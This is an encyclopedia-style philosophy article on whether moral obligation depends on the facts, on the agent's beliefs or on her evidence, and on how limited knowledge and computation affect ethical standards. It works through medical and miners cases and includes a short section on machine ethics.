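# Ethical norms for ideal and for bounded agents, and what they mean for machine ethics

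## The question and the terms it needs

Ethics is the branch of philosophy that studies how people ought to act. Many ethical theories contain a standard that only an agent with complete knowledge and unlimited reasoning ability could apply directly. People know far less, think slowly, and usually have to act before they have finished thinking. Some moral philosophers hold that the standard still applies to limited agents, who often fall short of it. Others hold that a standard of right action must suit the abilities of the agents it applies to. The dispute draws on decision theory (the mathematical study of choice) and on the theory of knowledge. It also matters in machine ethics, where engineers must decide what a device with finite memory and partial data should do.

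An *idealised agent* is an imagined agent with full information, unlimited reasoning power, or both. A *bounded agent* has limited information, computation, memory or time. Every human and every computer is a bounded agent.

### A prescription before the test results

A doctor in an emergency department suspects septic shock, in which an infection has set off a reaction so severe that the patient's blood pressure is collapsing. A blood culture, in which a laboratory grows whatever is living in a blood sample, can identify the germ and show which drugs kill it, but it is slow. In *The Impact of Early Empirical Antibiotic Therapy*, a study of patients with *Klebsiella* bacteria in the blood, the hospital laboratory incubated sample bottles for up to five days and then grew positive samples on plates for another 18 to 24 hours. The patient cannot wait that long. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign's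 guidelines for adults (2026) recommend drawing the blood first where possible, giving antimicrobial drugs ideally within an hour of recognising shock, and narrowing the treatment once the results arrive.

So the doctor picks a drug without knowing the germ, and sometimes the drug does not match it. *Clinical characteristics of microbiologically inappropriate empiric antibiotics in emergency department patients* reports that 11 of 118 emergency patients with bacteria in the blood (9.3%) first received treatment that did not match their germ. Suppose this happens to our doctor's patient. What should the doctor have done?

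The question has at least three readings. It can mean "which drug would in fact have worked best?", and the answer is then the drug the culture result pointed to days later. It can mean "which drug did her evidence favour?", and the answer may well be the drug she gave if nine in ten such infections respond to it. Or it can mean "which drug could she have settled on in the few minutes she had?"

That last reading usually gives the same answer as the reading about evidence, but not always. Suppose she had seen every relevant figure: the ward's resistance rates, the patient's age and kidney function, and earlier courses of antibiotics. A statistician who spent a weekend combining those figures would have found that they favoured a different drug. Her evidence then supported one drug, but the best conclusion she could reach by the deadline was to prescribe another.

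Some philosophers hold the *objective view*, that duty depends on the facts, whether or not the agent knows them, while others hold the *prospective view*, that it depends on the agent's evidence. Bounded rationality, the theory of how agents with limited time and computing power ought to think, deals with what an agent could work out in time.

The doctor must also decide how long to keep investigating. For a patient who may have sepsis but is not in shock, the Surviving Sepsis Campaign suggests a brief, rapid investigation, with drugs given within three hours if concern persists. If infection is unlikely and the patient is not in shock, it suggests deferring the drugs and monitoring the patient closely. The panel that wrote these recommendations is also a bounded agent, since it rates the certainty of the evidence for all of these timings as very low.

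### What limits an agent

The most obvious limit is missing information, as when the doctor does not know which germ she is fighting. False beliefs are a limit of the same kind, and in one way they are worse, because a person who holds one does not realize that anything is missing. In Holly Smith's *Using Moral Principles to Guide Decisions*, a husband follows the rule of giving his wife a card on their wedding anniversary and on no other day. He decides to give her the card today because he wrongly believes it is their anniversary, which is actually next week. The rule has in one sense guided his decision, even though he is about to break it.

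Limited reasoning is a different problem, in which the agent has the facts but lacks the computing power, memory or time to do enough with them. The psychologist George Miller estimated in 1956 that human short-term memory holds about seven items, and later work has put the figure nearer four, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents*. The same article cites the philosopher John Pollock's calculation that a person may easily make 300 small decisions in a week. If each has only two options, there are 2^300 possible plans for the week, or roughly 10^90, which is more than the estimated number of elementary particles in the universe. Neither more information nor a much faster brain would let a person compare them all.

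Weakness of will and bias are different from limits on information and reasoning. Smith mentions an observant Jew who knows that dietary law forbids the pork chop in front of her but finds it too tempting to pass up. She has the facts and enough time to think, and so may a doctor who favours a brand because its salesman bought her lunch. The dispute over idealised and bounded agents is mainly about those limits, because someone who could have worked out the right act but did something else gives little reason to revise the standard. The distinction is blurry in places, since some biases look like side effects of mental shortcuts that save time.

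Describing an agent's limits is different from criticizing the agent for them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with two sentences: "Young children cannot run a mile in under four minutes" states a fact about children, whereas "young children are not excellent runners" measures them against a standard. Everyone in the dispute can accept the facts about what people can know and compute, but they disagree about how those facts affect the standard.

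### Expected value

To say which act is "best on the evidence", one needs a way to compare acts whose results are uncertain. The usual measure is *expected value*: the sum of the values of an act's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Take an act with two possible outcomes, worth *v*₁ and *v*₂, where the first has probability *p*:

expected value = *p* × *v*₁ + (1 − *p*) × *v*₂

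In an invented example, the usual drug is worth 100 to the patient if the germ is susceptible to it and 20 if the germ is resistant, and the chance that the germ is susceptible is 0.9. The expected value of giving the drug is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 20 = 92. A stronger drug kills the germ in either case but damages the kidneys, so it is worth 85 whether or not the germ is resistant to the usual drug. The usual drug therefore has the higher expected value. If the germ turns out to be resistant, the stronger drug would have been better (85 against 20), but the usual drug still had the higher expected value at the time of the decision.

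Which drug ranks higher depends on the probability. The two drugs tie when 100*p* + 20(1 − *p*) = 85, which is at *p* = 0.8125. A doctor who moves from a hospital where 10% of these germs are resistant to one where 25% are should therefore change the drug she usually prescribes, if maximising expected value is the right aim. Someone also has to supply the probabilities and values that the formula needs. The number of outcomes to evaluate grows quickly too. Ten drugs, given singly or in pairs, make 55 possible treatments, and with six candidate germs that means 330 outcomes, which would burden a doctor at a bedside but not a computer.

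### What people use a moral standard for

People use moral standards to judge which acts are right, to guide choices, and to decide who deserves blame. A standard that suits one of these uses may not suit another.

The standard "give the drug that will in fact do the patient most good" is a plausible account of which prescription was right, since doctors order cultures precisely to find that drug. But it is useless as guidance in the first hour, because the doctor does not yet know which drug that is. The philosopher Eugene Bales described this difficulty in a point that Smith takes up. A person with no idea of the consequences of her options can still derive the instruction "perform the act that would maximise utility" from utilitarianism, the theory that she ought to produce the most well-being. However, she cannot tell which of the acts open to her fits that description.

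Blame can also be separated from rightness. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism*, Alice buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home, and the bus crashes in a freak accident that kills him. Some utilitarians accept that Alice acted wrongly, given how things turned out, but say that nobody should blame her. Peter Graham, in *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness*, goes further with a case in which Chen can flip a light switch to help Gomez look for her wallet. Unknown to Chen, somebody has wired the switch to a bomb that will kill twenty people. On the objective view, which Graham defends with some reservations, flipping the switch is wrong. Yet Chen would deserve blame for *not* flipping it, since as far as she can tell she would be refusing a favour that has no downside. Those who find that result absurd have a reason to reject the objective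 view, while those who accept it must explain blame by something other than wrongness, most naturally the agent's own beliefs. Smith (2022), in *Moral Decision Guides*, holds that blame for an objectively wrong act depends partly on whether the agent believes the act is wrong in light of her uncertainty.

A rule can also guide people well and still be a poor account of what makes an act right. "In septic shock, give antimicrobials within the hour" is excellent guidance, and a hospital can fairly hold staff to it. But the hour matters only because delay can endanger the patient's survival.

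Philosophers distinguish a *criterion of rightness*, which states what makes acts right or wrong, from a *decision procedure*, which is a method an agent can follow to choose an act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses investing as an analogy. Total return is the criterion of a good investment, but the best way to choose may be to buy an index fund and stop trying to pick winners. The two are easy to confuse because, as Brad Hooker observes in *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism*, it seems natural that someone who accepts a criterion will try to apply it consciously in everyday decisions.

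### The main moral theories

Four families of theory supply most of the standards in dispute. Consequentialists hold that whether an act is right depends only on consequences, either its own or those of something related to it, such as a rule; utilitarianism is the best-known version. Deontologists hold that moral norms forbid some choices however good the effects would be, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) describes the most familiar form of the view. Contractualists, in T. M. Scanlon's formula, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, hold that an act is wrong if it conflicts with any set of principles that no one could reasonably reject as a basis for general agreement. Virtue ethicists start from moral character: where a utilitarian would help a stranger because it increases well-being and a deontologist because a rule requires it,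 a virtue ethicist would point out that helping is charitable or benevolent. (The comparison comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003).)

Agents' limits make moral theories in general hard to apply, though discussions of limited agents focus mostly on consequentialism, because the consequences of an act continue indefinitely and nobody can trace them all. Smith lists cases for the deontologist: a speaker may be unsure whether what she is about to say is untrue and so a lie, a juror whether the defendant is guilty, and a diner whether the jacket he is reaching for is his own. A contractualist has to work out which principles other people could reasonably reject, which takes a lot of reasoning even when all the facts are known. A benevolent person who misreads what a friend needs can do harm out of kindness.

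### Machine ethics

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* defines *machine ethics* as ethics for machines as subjects that act, rather than for the people who use them. The philosopher James Moor divided machine agents into four types. An *ethical impact agent* merely has effects that matter morally (Moor's example is a robot jockey). An *implicit ethical agent*, such as a safe autopilot, has good behaviour built into its design. An *explicit ethical agent* does some moral reasoning of its own, for example by using formal methods to estimate utility. A *full ethical agent* can make moral judgments and justify them, as an average adult can.

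The limits discussed above affect these types differently. The designers of a safe autopilot do the moral thinking beforehand, without time pressure. An explicit ethical agent has to calculate while the situation unfolds, so, like the doctor, it has limited time and must choose between acting now and finding out more. *Discerning What Matters* (2025), a study by a group at the Australian National University of moral competence in large language models, argues that a model that always delivers a verdict, whether or not it has enough information, may do well in standard evaluations and badly in real decisions. Blame is the use of a moral standard that carries over to machines least easily, since few people think that an autopilot can deserve it. Criteria of rightness and decision procedures carry over readily, and a programmer cannot leave the procedure vague.

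### Two broad answers

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers respond to the limits of real agents either by treating those limits as irrelevant to the standard or by building them into their theory.

On the first answer, an agent's limits are shortcomings. The doctor whose drug failed did not do what she ought to have done, though she has an excellent excuse. Defenders sometimes draw a comparison with physics, where a model without friction still shows how force and mass relate. They argue that an account of the idealised agent can likewise show limited agents what to approximate.

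On the second answer, an agent's limits help determine the standard. If no one could have followed a requirement at the bedside, it never applied to the doctor, and she did what she ought to have done. People who give this answer often think that ethics is practical, so a theory that cannot guide people must be false. Graham (2019), reviewing Smith's book *Making Morality Work*, reports that many philosophers have held some version of this idea.

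Some positions combine the two. In *Making Morality Work*, Smith (2018) rejects both the view that a moral theory need only state what makes acts right and the view that a theory is false if it is unusable. She proposes a two-tier theory, with an account of rightness above a set of usable decision guides. A philosopher can also treat ignorance one way and limited reasoning the other. For example, the claim that the doctor ought to maximise expected value on her evidence allows fully for her ignorance but not for her limited reasoning, since she might need a weekend of statistics to work out which drug does so.

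## Whether duty depends on the facts or on the agent's evidence

Philosophers study ignorance apart from slow thinking by imagining an agent who draws sensible conclusions from her evidence but does not have all the facts. They ask whether a fact outside her evidence can make her action wrong. G. E. Moore held in 1912 that it can, and philosophers still disagree whether he was right.

### Three views of obligation

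Zimmerman, in *Living with Uncertainty* (2008), states the rival answers as conditions on what an agent morally ought to do, all things considered. Slightly simplified, they are:

- *Objective view*: an agent ought to do something exactly when it is in fact the best of her options.
- *Subjective view*: an agent ought to do something exactly when she believes it to be the best of her options.
- *Prospective view*: an agent ought to do something exactly when, given her evidence, it has the highest expected value of her options.

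"Best" can mean best by any moral theory's standard. A utilitarian ranks acts by the well-being they produce, a rule-consequentialist by whether they fit the most beneficial rules, and a virtue ethicist by the compassion or cruelty they display. Two utilitarians can therefore disagree about whether duty depends on the facts or on the agent's evidence, and so can two virtue ethicists.

The views give different answers when the facts, the agent's beliefs and her evidence support different choices. In one of Zimmerman's cases, a physician, Jill, is choosing a drug for her patient John's skin complaint. Drug A would in fact be best for him, Jill believes drug B would be, and the evidence available to her favours drug C. She ought to give A on the objective view, B on the subjective view and C on the prospective view.

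Moore held the objective view, as did W. D. Ross in *The Right and the Good* (1930). H. A. Prichard then persuaded Ross of the subjective view with his lecture "Duty and Ignorance of Fact" (1932), and Ross defended it in *Foundations of Ethics* (1939). Recent objectivists include Graham, Fred Feldman and, for most of her career, Judith Jarvis Thomson. Frank Jackson and Zimmerman are leading defenders of the prospective view.

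Anyone who tells agents to maximise expected value has to say whose beliefs, probabilities and values to use, as Mason (2013) points out in *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness*. They could be the ones the agent actually has or the ones it would be reasonable for her to have. Jackson's version is a hybrid that uses the agent's actual beliefs but the correct values. Mason would use the beliefs, probabilities and values of a reasonable person, who thinks well enough but need not think perfectly. Zimmerman bases everything on the agent's evidence, including how much each outcome is worth, and calls the resulting quantity *expectable* value.

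Letting an agent's evidence determine what is valuable is risky. In a critical notice of *Living with Uncertainty*, Littlejohn imagines a father choosing between two vaccines that protect his daughter equally well against cervical cancer, one of which also protects her against HPV, a sexually transmitted virus. The father counts the extra protection as a drawback because he wants the fear of disease to keep her from premarital sex. Littlejohn says he does not know how to describe the father's evidence about what is valuable. He is much surer that the father fails his daughter, and he worries that the choice may be acceptable on the prospective view.

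The subjective view, on which people's duty is to do what they believe is best, has few defenders now. Ross argued that people can always know whether they are doing their duty, and that they can know whether they are doing what they believe is best but not whether it really is best. Zimmerman replies that the first claim needs its own defence. Besides, people could infer that they had done their duty from having done what they believed best only if they already accepted the subjective view. Ross also suggested that people deserve blame exactly when they fail in a duty, and that blame depends on belief, but this would rule out blameless wrongdoing. Kiesewetter (2011), in *"Ought" and the Perspective of the Agent*, objects that the subjective view would let people escape a duty by not believing an inconvenient truth for which they have overwhelming evidence.

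### The drug case and the miners

The main counterexample to the objective view is a case that Jackson published in 1991, with a structure that Donald Regan had devised in 1980. Smith (2011), in *The "Prospective View" of Obligation*, sets out Zimmerman's version, including his numbers. In this version, Jill has good evidence that drug B will partly cure John's skin complaint and that giving him nothing will leave him permanently incurable. One of drugs A and C will cure him completely and the other will kill him. A is in fact the cure, but Jill's evidence is evenly split on which is which.

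| Option | Possible outcomes | Expected value | Actual value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | Complete cure (50) or death (−100), each with probability 0.5 | −25 | 50 |
| Drug B | Partial cure (40) | 40 | 40 |
| Drug C | Complete cure (50) or death (−100), each with probability 0.5 | −25 | −100 |
| No drug | Permanent illness (0) | 0 | 0 |

A and C each have an expected value of 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × (−100) = −25. The ranking depends little on the exact numbers. On these values, Jill would need to be more than 93% sure that A was the cure for it to have a higher expected value than B, since 50*p* − 100(1 − *p*) exceeds 40 only when *p* is above 14/15.

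Nearly everyone agrees that a sensible doctor gives B. On the prospective view, she also ought to give B, but on the objective view, she ought to give A, and giving B is wrong.

Ordinary ignorance is less of a problem for objectivists. Littlejohn describes a simpler case in which all the doctor's evidence indicates that a drug is a complete cure, but it kills the patient. An objectivist can call that an excusable mistake, because the doctor was trying to do what was best. Jill, however, knows when she gives B that one of the other drugs is better, so she is not trying to do what is best.

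The case also rules out two rough ways of allowing for ignorance. One is that Jill should do whatever is most likely to be best, which excludes B because A and C each have a 50% chance of being best and B has none. The other is the subjective view in the form stated above, on which giving B is wrong because Jill believes she has a better option.

A second case, which philosophers credit to Regan and Derek Parfit, has the same structure with more lives at stake. In Muñoz and Spencer's version, from *Knowledge of Objective 'Oughts'* (2021), a disaster has trapped 100 miners in shaft A of a quarry, while shaft B is empty. A rescuer puts the odds at 50/50 that the miners are in either shaft. If she blocks the shaft they are in, all 100 live, but if she blocks the empty one, the other floods completely and they all drown. If she does nothing, both shafts flood partly and 10 miners die. Blocking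 a shaft saves 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50 miners on average, and doing nothing saves 90 for certain. So she should leave both shafts alone, although blocking shaft A would have saved everyone.

Moore argued that, under uncertainty, people may be justified in saying that they ought to do something if it is probably the best act, even if it turns out not to be. Kolodny and MacFarlane (2010), in *Ifs and Oughts*, reply that this defence does not help with the miners, since the rescuer is certain that doing nothing is not the best act. They also doubt the defence itself. A driver who comes to a blind intersection on a country road may think that very probably no car is coming and speeding through is best. She would still be wrong to conclude that she ought to speed through. If the only hazard were a mud puddle, the same odds would justify speeding through. An objective "ought" picks out the best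 act, but a choice under uncertainty also depends on how much worse the other outcomes are.

### The argument from conscientiousness

A determined objectivist can accept all this and hold firm. Feldman, Mason reports, considered a case with the structure of Jill's and still maintained that the right act is the one that is in fact best. Zimmerman has an argument meant to move even such a person:

1. A morally conscientious person never deliberately does what she believes to be morally wrong, all things considered.
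2. A conscientious doctor in Jill's position would give drug B.
3. If the objective view were true, giving B would be wrong, and a doctor in Jill's position who understood this would know it.
4. So the objective view is false.

The argument assumes that "ought" has a single meaning when a conscientious person asks what she ought to do, and that she treats avoiding wrongdoing as an absolute constraint. Objectivists have mostly challenged the second assumption.

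Graham makes this reply in *Moral Conscientiousness and the Subjectivism/Objectivism Debate about Moral Wrongness*. On his view, a conscientious person cares more about avoiding grave wrongs than slight ones, so she can knowingly commit a small wrong if every alternative carries a serious risk of a terrible one. Suppose, for illustration, that an act is wrong to the extent that it falls short of the best. Then giving B is wrong by 50 − 40 = 10. Giving A is not wrong if A is the cure, but it is wrong by 150 if A is the poison, so its expected wrongness is 75. A doctor who takes the objective view seriously wants to keep her expected wrongdoing low, so she gives B.

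On this measure, minimising the expected shortfall always selects the same act as maximising expected value, because the value of the best available option is the same whichever act Jill chooses. The two views then recommend the same act and disagree only about whether to call it wrong.

Littlejohn suggests another reply for objectivists. Suppose a teacher thinks law school would be best for a student but knows she will never apply, so he tells her to choose a good graduate programme in philosophy. His advice is about what is best given that she will not go to law school. Jill's thought that she ought to give B might likewise be about what she ought to do given that she cannot tell A from C. Littlejohn concedes that objectivists would still need an account of these conditional duties, because Zimmerman's would not suit them.

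Smith gives a different argument against the constraint. Suppose that Jill is unsure which moral view is true and has evidence that makes the objective view 0.9998 probable. If she gives B, she runs a 0.9998 chance of doing wrong. She should still give it, because A and C are so dangerous, and Zimmerman agrees that conscientious people may run risks of wrongdoing. The same holds if the probability rises to 0.99998. Smith asks what reason there could be for allowing all these gambles but forbidding the same act once Jill believes outright that it is wrong. Even if believing something is different in kind from thinking it extremely probable, nothing about John's situation changes when Jill forms the belief, and it is hard to see why a person who cares about him should then switch to a drug that may kill him. Smith also describes a doctor, Harry, who sensibly does what he knows is wrong on the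 prospective view, so the argument would refute that view too.

These replies seriously weaken the argument, but they raise a problem of their own. Kiesewetter relies on a principle that most philosophers of practical reason accept, that a rational person intends to do what she concludes she ought to do. If Jill is an objectivist, she concludes that she ought not to give B, since withholding it is a necessary step towards giving the cure. If she forms the matching intention, she has to risk John's life to treat a rash. If she does not, her conclusion about what she ought to do has played no part in her decision.

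Graham would say that it plays an indirect part, and he compares morality with self-interest. Hedonism about well-being, the theory that pleasure and pain alone determine how well off a person is, does not mention beliefs or evidence. Yet a selfish person can use it under uncertainty. She takes the values of the possible outcomes from hedonism, then uses a reasonable decision theory to choose an act. Graham sees no reason why a conscientious person could not use an objective moral theory in the same way. This shows that an objective theory can supply the values for a decision, but it does not answer Kiesewetter's point, because Jill still has to disregard the verdict that she ought not to give B.

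Zimmerman's argument also has a limited range. Kiesewetter (2018) observes in *What kind of perspectivism?* that it needs an option like drug B, which is worse than the best option but much better than the worst. Some moral theories leave no room for one. For a rule-consequentialist, an act either conforms to the best rules or does not, and for a Kantian, it either rests on a principle that everyone could act on or does not. Zimmerman offers a Kantian example in which a friend is short of money and it is unclear whether respect calls for offering help or for keeping out of the friend's affairs, so a compromise may be the best bet. Kiesewetter replies that even if respect comes in degrees, passing a yes-or-no test does not. The example also assumes that a person's evidence can leave her unable to tell what respect demands, whereas Kant thought that ordinary people could always work out what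 the moral law requires.

### Advice from someone who knows more

The prospective view also has a problem with advice from better-informed people. Suppose Jill asks her colleague Jack, who knows that A is the cure, what she ought to do. The natural answer is that she ought to give A. But her evidence still favours B, so on the prospective view that answer seems false.

Kolodny and MacFarlane use the miners case to sharpen the problem. A rescuer concludes that she ought to leave both shafts open. An adviser who knows where the miners are disagrees and says, "No, you ought to block shaft A." If "ought" always referred to the rescuer's own evidence, he would have nothing to disagree with, because she has drawn the right conclusion from what she knows.

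Ross, following Prichard, suggested that giving the advice can make it true, because once the rescuer hears it, her evidence changes and she ought to block shaft A. This does not explain why the adviser says "no" to her earlier claim, which would still have been correct when she made it. The suggestion also fails when she has good reason to distrust the adviser, because then his words do not give her the knowledge he has. And even before he speaks, the adviser presumably believes that she ought to block shaft A.

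In 2008, Zimmerman responded that Jack may be justified in telling Jill that she ought to give A, because saying so is prospectively best, even though it is not yet true. That makes good advice a kind of justified falsehood, and Zimmerman later looked for a better answer. In *Ignorance and Moral Obligation* (2014), he interprets Jill's question as being about what she would be obliged to do later if she and Jack both did everything they ought to do in the meantime. Jack ought to share what he knows, and Jill would then have the evidence for A, so A is the right answer.

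Kiesewetter tests this interpretation on a case he calls Jackass. Jill asks Jack which drug is the cure, and Jack knows but just shrugs. If both did what they ought to do, Jill would end up obliged to give A or C, so on Zimmerman's interpretation she already knows that B is the wrong answer to her question. But a conscientious doctor whose colleague refuses to help would give B. She would then be knowingly doing what is wrong in the sense she asked about, which Zimmerman's argument against the objective view rules out.

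Kiesewetter's solution relies on the fact that Jill asks now about an act she will perform later. What she ought to do later depends on the evidence she will have by then if she does everything she has decisive reason to do in the meantime. Jack's conduct, by contrast, is taken as it will actually be. If he is about to tell her that A is the cure, then "you ought to give A" is true when he says it, and it answers the question she asked. If he is going to shrug, she ought to give B. Kiesewetter does not present this as a special rule for advice, since any theory needs some account of present duties to act later. For example, a promise made on Monday to help on Friday is already binding on Monday.

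The solution works when the adviser can convince the person advised. Littlejohn describes an adviser who knows that the doctor will ignore her, because the neighbourhood is full of bad advisers and he has learned to disregard them. Her advice to give A still seems true. It is hard to see how it could be true on Kiesewetter's account, since the doctor will reasonably never acquire the evidence. Kiesewetter acknowledges that untrusted advisers raise further questions, and that his account makes the truth of advice depend partly on whether the adviser decides to share what she knows.

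### Finding out what one ought to do

A doctor who orders a blood culture seems to be trying to discover which drug she ought to give. On a simple prospective view, she already knows which drug that is, and the result will change her duty rather than reveal it. A prospectivist can add that ordering the culture has high expected value, so the view does not excuse laziness. That gives the doctor a duty to investigate, but it misdescribes her aim, because she is not hoping to replace a perfectly good duty with a new one.

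Kiesewetter treats inquiry the same way as advice. If the doctor ought to order the culture on Monday, its result is part of the evidence that determines what she ought to prescribe on Wednesday. So on Monday she can wonder what her duty on Wednesday will be, and the test result will help her find out. What she ought to prescribe on Monday depends only on the evidence she has then, because the patient cannot wait for the result.

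This account cannot accommodate hindsight. When the result arrives on Wednesday, the doctor may say that she now sees what she ought to have given on Monday. She could not have had that evidence on Monday however well she behaved, so on Kiesewetter's view her remark is false if she means it literally. An objectivist can accept it as literally true.

Objectivists also have to account for duties to inquire. If a person's duty were whatever she ought to do if she knew everything, nobody would ever have a duty to learn anything. Objectivists usually respond by counting a person's ignorance as one of the facts of her situation when the purpose of the act is to learn. They can then agree that a journalist who has not confirmed a story ought to double-check it, provided this duty does not depend on whether she knows the reasons for checking.

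Philosophers still discuss the problems of advice and inquiry. Recent papers that cite *"Ought" and the Perspective of the Agent* include Inken Titz's *A Zetetic Approach to Perspectivism* (2025), where "zetetic" means "concerning inquiry", and Daniele Bruno's *Risk, Recklessness, and Objectivism* (2026).

### Several senses of "ought"

Both sides may be right, if they use "right" in different senses. Mason describes how people can judge the same prescription differently. Jill may learn later that blood type determines which drug is the cure, and say that the right thing would have been to give that drug. Her patient may say, just as naturally, that she did the right thing in playing safe. Ross thought that many such disputes dissolve once people notice that one of them means objective rightness and the other subjective rightness. Parfit also held that "right" and "wrong" have many senses,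 all useful.

Zimmerman thinks that this does not help the person who has to act. If Jill were told that she objectively ought to give John one drug, subjectively another and prospectively a third, she would ask which "ought" to act on, because she can give him only one drug. Graham disagrees with Zimmerman about the answer but agrees that there is a single question. It is the question a conscientious person asks when she wonders what would be wrong, and the one Kantians and utilitarians are arguing about.

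Kolodny and MacFarlane add that two senses would not be enough. In their version there are ten miners, and leaving both shafts open seems certain to drown just one. Suppose the adviser does not know where the miners are but knows more than the rescuer about how the water will flow. He knows that leaving both shafts open will save all ten if they are in shaft A and drown all ten if they are in B. Blocking B would do the reverse. Blocking A would drown one miner wherever they are. He tells her that she ought to block A. That is not the best act in light of all the facts, nor the best in light of her evidence, so his "ought" would need a third sense, and further cases would require still more.

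A more flexible proposal is that "ought" has one meaning but refers to different bodies of evidence in different conversations, much as "here" refers to different places. If each speaker means her own evidence, the rescuer and her adviser do not disagree, just as someone in Miami who says "It is warm here" does not disagree with someone in Anchorage who says "It is not warm here." If both mean the evidence of everyone who might contribute, they do disagree. But then the rescuer cannot justifiably conclude that she ought to leave the shafts open, because some stranger may know where the miners are.

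Kolodny and MacFarlane prefer to revise a rule of logic. It seems true that if the miners are in A, the rescuers ought to block A, and that if the miners are in B, they ought to block B. Since the miners are in one or the other, it follows by ordinary reasoning that the rescuers ought to block one of the shafts. This contradicts the sensible conclusion that they ought to block neither. Kolodny and MacFarlane conclude that *modus ponens*, the rule that lets us infer "Q" from "if P then Q" and "P", has exceptions for sentences like these. They argue that most everyday uses of the rule still work.

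Separating the senses of "ought" explains judgments made in hindsight, which Kiesewetter's account does not. But it describes how people talk and leaves open which "ought" should settle a decision. Kiesewetter is willing to accept that several qualified senses are useful as long as one of them settles decisions, and Jill's case is good evidence that the objective sense does not.

### The new miners puzzle

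Someone who keeps both an objective and a prospective "ought" may still hope that the objective one has more authority. The prospective "ought" would then be a fallback for people who cannot tell what they objectively ought to do. Muñoz and Spencer argue against this picture. (They call the other "ought" subjective, but they assume that agents' beliefs fit their evidence, so it corresponds to the prospective one here.)

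The picture suggests that if a person *knows* that she objectively ought to do something, then she prospectively ought to do it. The original miners case is consistent with this principle, because the rescuer does not know which shaft she objectively ought to block. But the principle seems to fail for the less specific act of blocking *a* shaft. The rescuer knows that either she objectively ought to block A or she objectively ought to block B, and blocking either one entails blocking a shaft. If a person ought to do one thing, and doing it entails doing another, it seems that she ought to do the other as well. For example, someone who ought to go to Paris ought to go to France. So the rescuer knows that she objectively ought to block a shaft. Yet she plainly should not block one, because she would have to guess which and might drown everyone.

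A further case suggests that restricting the principle to fully specific acts would make it too weak. An avalanche has trapped 100 climbers in one of two caves, and a rescue leader cannot tell which. If her team tries the wrong cave first, 50 will die. Ten more will die on the way down unless the team has snowmobiles. Sending snowmobiles therefore raises the number saved from 90 to 100 if the team goes to the right cave first, and from 40 to 50 if it does not. The leader does not know which complete plan is best, but she knows that she objectively ought to send the snowmobiles, and this time she should act on what she knows.

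Muñoz and Spencer explain the difference by comparing values. Sending the snowmobiles does more good whatever else the leader chooses, whereas blocking a shaft does more good only if the rescuer happens to pick the right one. This explanation doesn't use the objective "ought", and they conclude that any authority people sense in that "ought" belongs to the objective values behind it. This fits the exchange between Graham and Kiesewetter, in which an objective theory's account of how good each outcome would be helped Jill, but its verdict about B did not. An objectivist who treats wrongness as something to recognise and regret, and who leaves the choice of act to decision theory, can accept this conclusion fairly easily.

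Chappell (2020), in *Monotonicity and Inadvisable Oughts*, rejects the step from "she ought to block this particular shaft" to "she ought to block a shaft". He argues that whether the rescuer objectively ought to block a shaft depends on which one she would block, and that she ought not to if she would pick the empty one. He imagines asking an all-knowing, benevolent adviser, who can answer only yes or no, "Should I block a shaft?" The adviser would say no to someone about to pick the wrong shaft.

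Muñoz replies in the discussion below Chappell's post that "you don't have to block a shaft" clearly implies "you don't have to block shaft A". If so, having to block shaft A must imply having to block a shaft, and he thinks "ought" behaves in the same way. Chappell accepts this for "have to" but sees no reason why every "ought" should work this way, since some mean something closer to "it is advisable to". Spencer, also replying there, still thinks the English word "ought" never has the meaning Chappell wants, but he allows that ethicists might do better to study the notion Chappell describes than what people objectively ought to do.

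## Whether an agent can be required to do what it cannot work out

The prospective view allows for what an agent does not know, but not for how slowly she thinks. Her evidence can favour an act that she has no time to identify. In von Kriegstein's *The Radical Behavioral Challenge and Wide-Scope Obligations in Business*, Adelaida finds a bomb that will kill innocent people in 30 seconds unless someone enters a code. A note on the keyboard gives the code as the square root of (3323344 + 363831)/147487. She has no calculator and cannot work out the answer in time, so the bomb goes off.

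The code was 5, and a perfect reasoner with exactly Adelaida's evidence would have been certain of it. If her duty was to do whatever had the highest expected value on that evidence, she had a duty to press 5. The emergency doctor is in a similar position, with figures that would take a statistician a weekend to combine.

Zimmerman told Smith in correspondence that he was unsure whether it could ever be impossible for someone to discover what is prospectively best. Smith thinks it is obvious that some people will lack the time, information or cognitive skill to discover it.

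### Harry's choice

In 2011 Smith used this gap to argue against the prospective view. Her example is a physician, Harry, whose patient Renee has a moderately serious tremor. He can leave it untreated (option E) or prescribe treatment F or treatment G. The tremor may disappear whichever he chooses, but each option puts one of Renee's limbs at risk. A cure is worth 10 and a continuing tremor −10. The worst result of each option is that the tremor continues and Renee loses the use of a limb.

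| Option | Limb at risk | Value of losing its use | Worst possible total |
|---|---|---|---|
| E (no treatment) | Right foot | −20 | −30 |
| F | Left hand | −100 | −110 |
| G | Right hand | −150 | −160 |

Harry cannot estimate how probable any of these outcomes is. A reliable senior colleague tells him that E does not maximise expected value, but not which treatment does.

Smith thinks that a conscientious doctor would still choose E. Harry knows that F or G is a better bet than E, but he would have to guess which, and Renee could lose the use of a hand if he guessed wrong. The colleague's remark is also less reassuring than it sounds. The expected value of E is at least −30, and that of F is at most 10 minus 100 times the chance of losing the left hand. So if F is a better bet than E, we can conclude only that this chance is below 40%. The corresponding limit for G is about 27%. Harry learns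 that at least one treatment is within its limit, but the other could be far more dangerous.

To make the colleague's remark plausible, Smith supplies probabilities that he might have had in mind for E and F. Without treatment, Renee has a 20% chance of a cure and a 90% chance of losing the use of her foot. With F, she has a 90% chance of a cure and a 1% chance of losing the use of her left hand. The expected values are:

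E: 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−10) + 0.9 × (−20) = −24

F: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−10) + 0.01 × (−100) = 7

(Smith's table gives the chance of keeping the hand as 0.9, which should be 0.99. The error does not affect the total, because keeping the hand has a value of 0.) A doctor who knew these figures would prescribe F.

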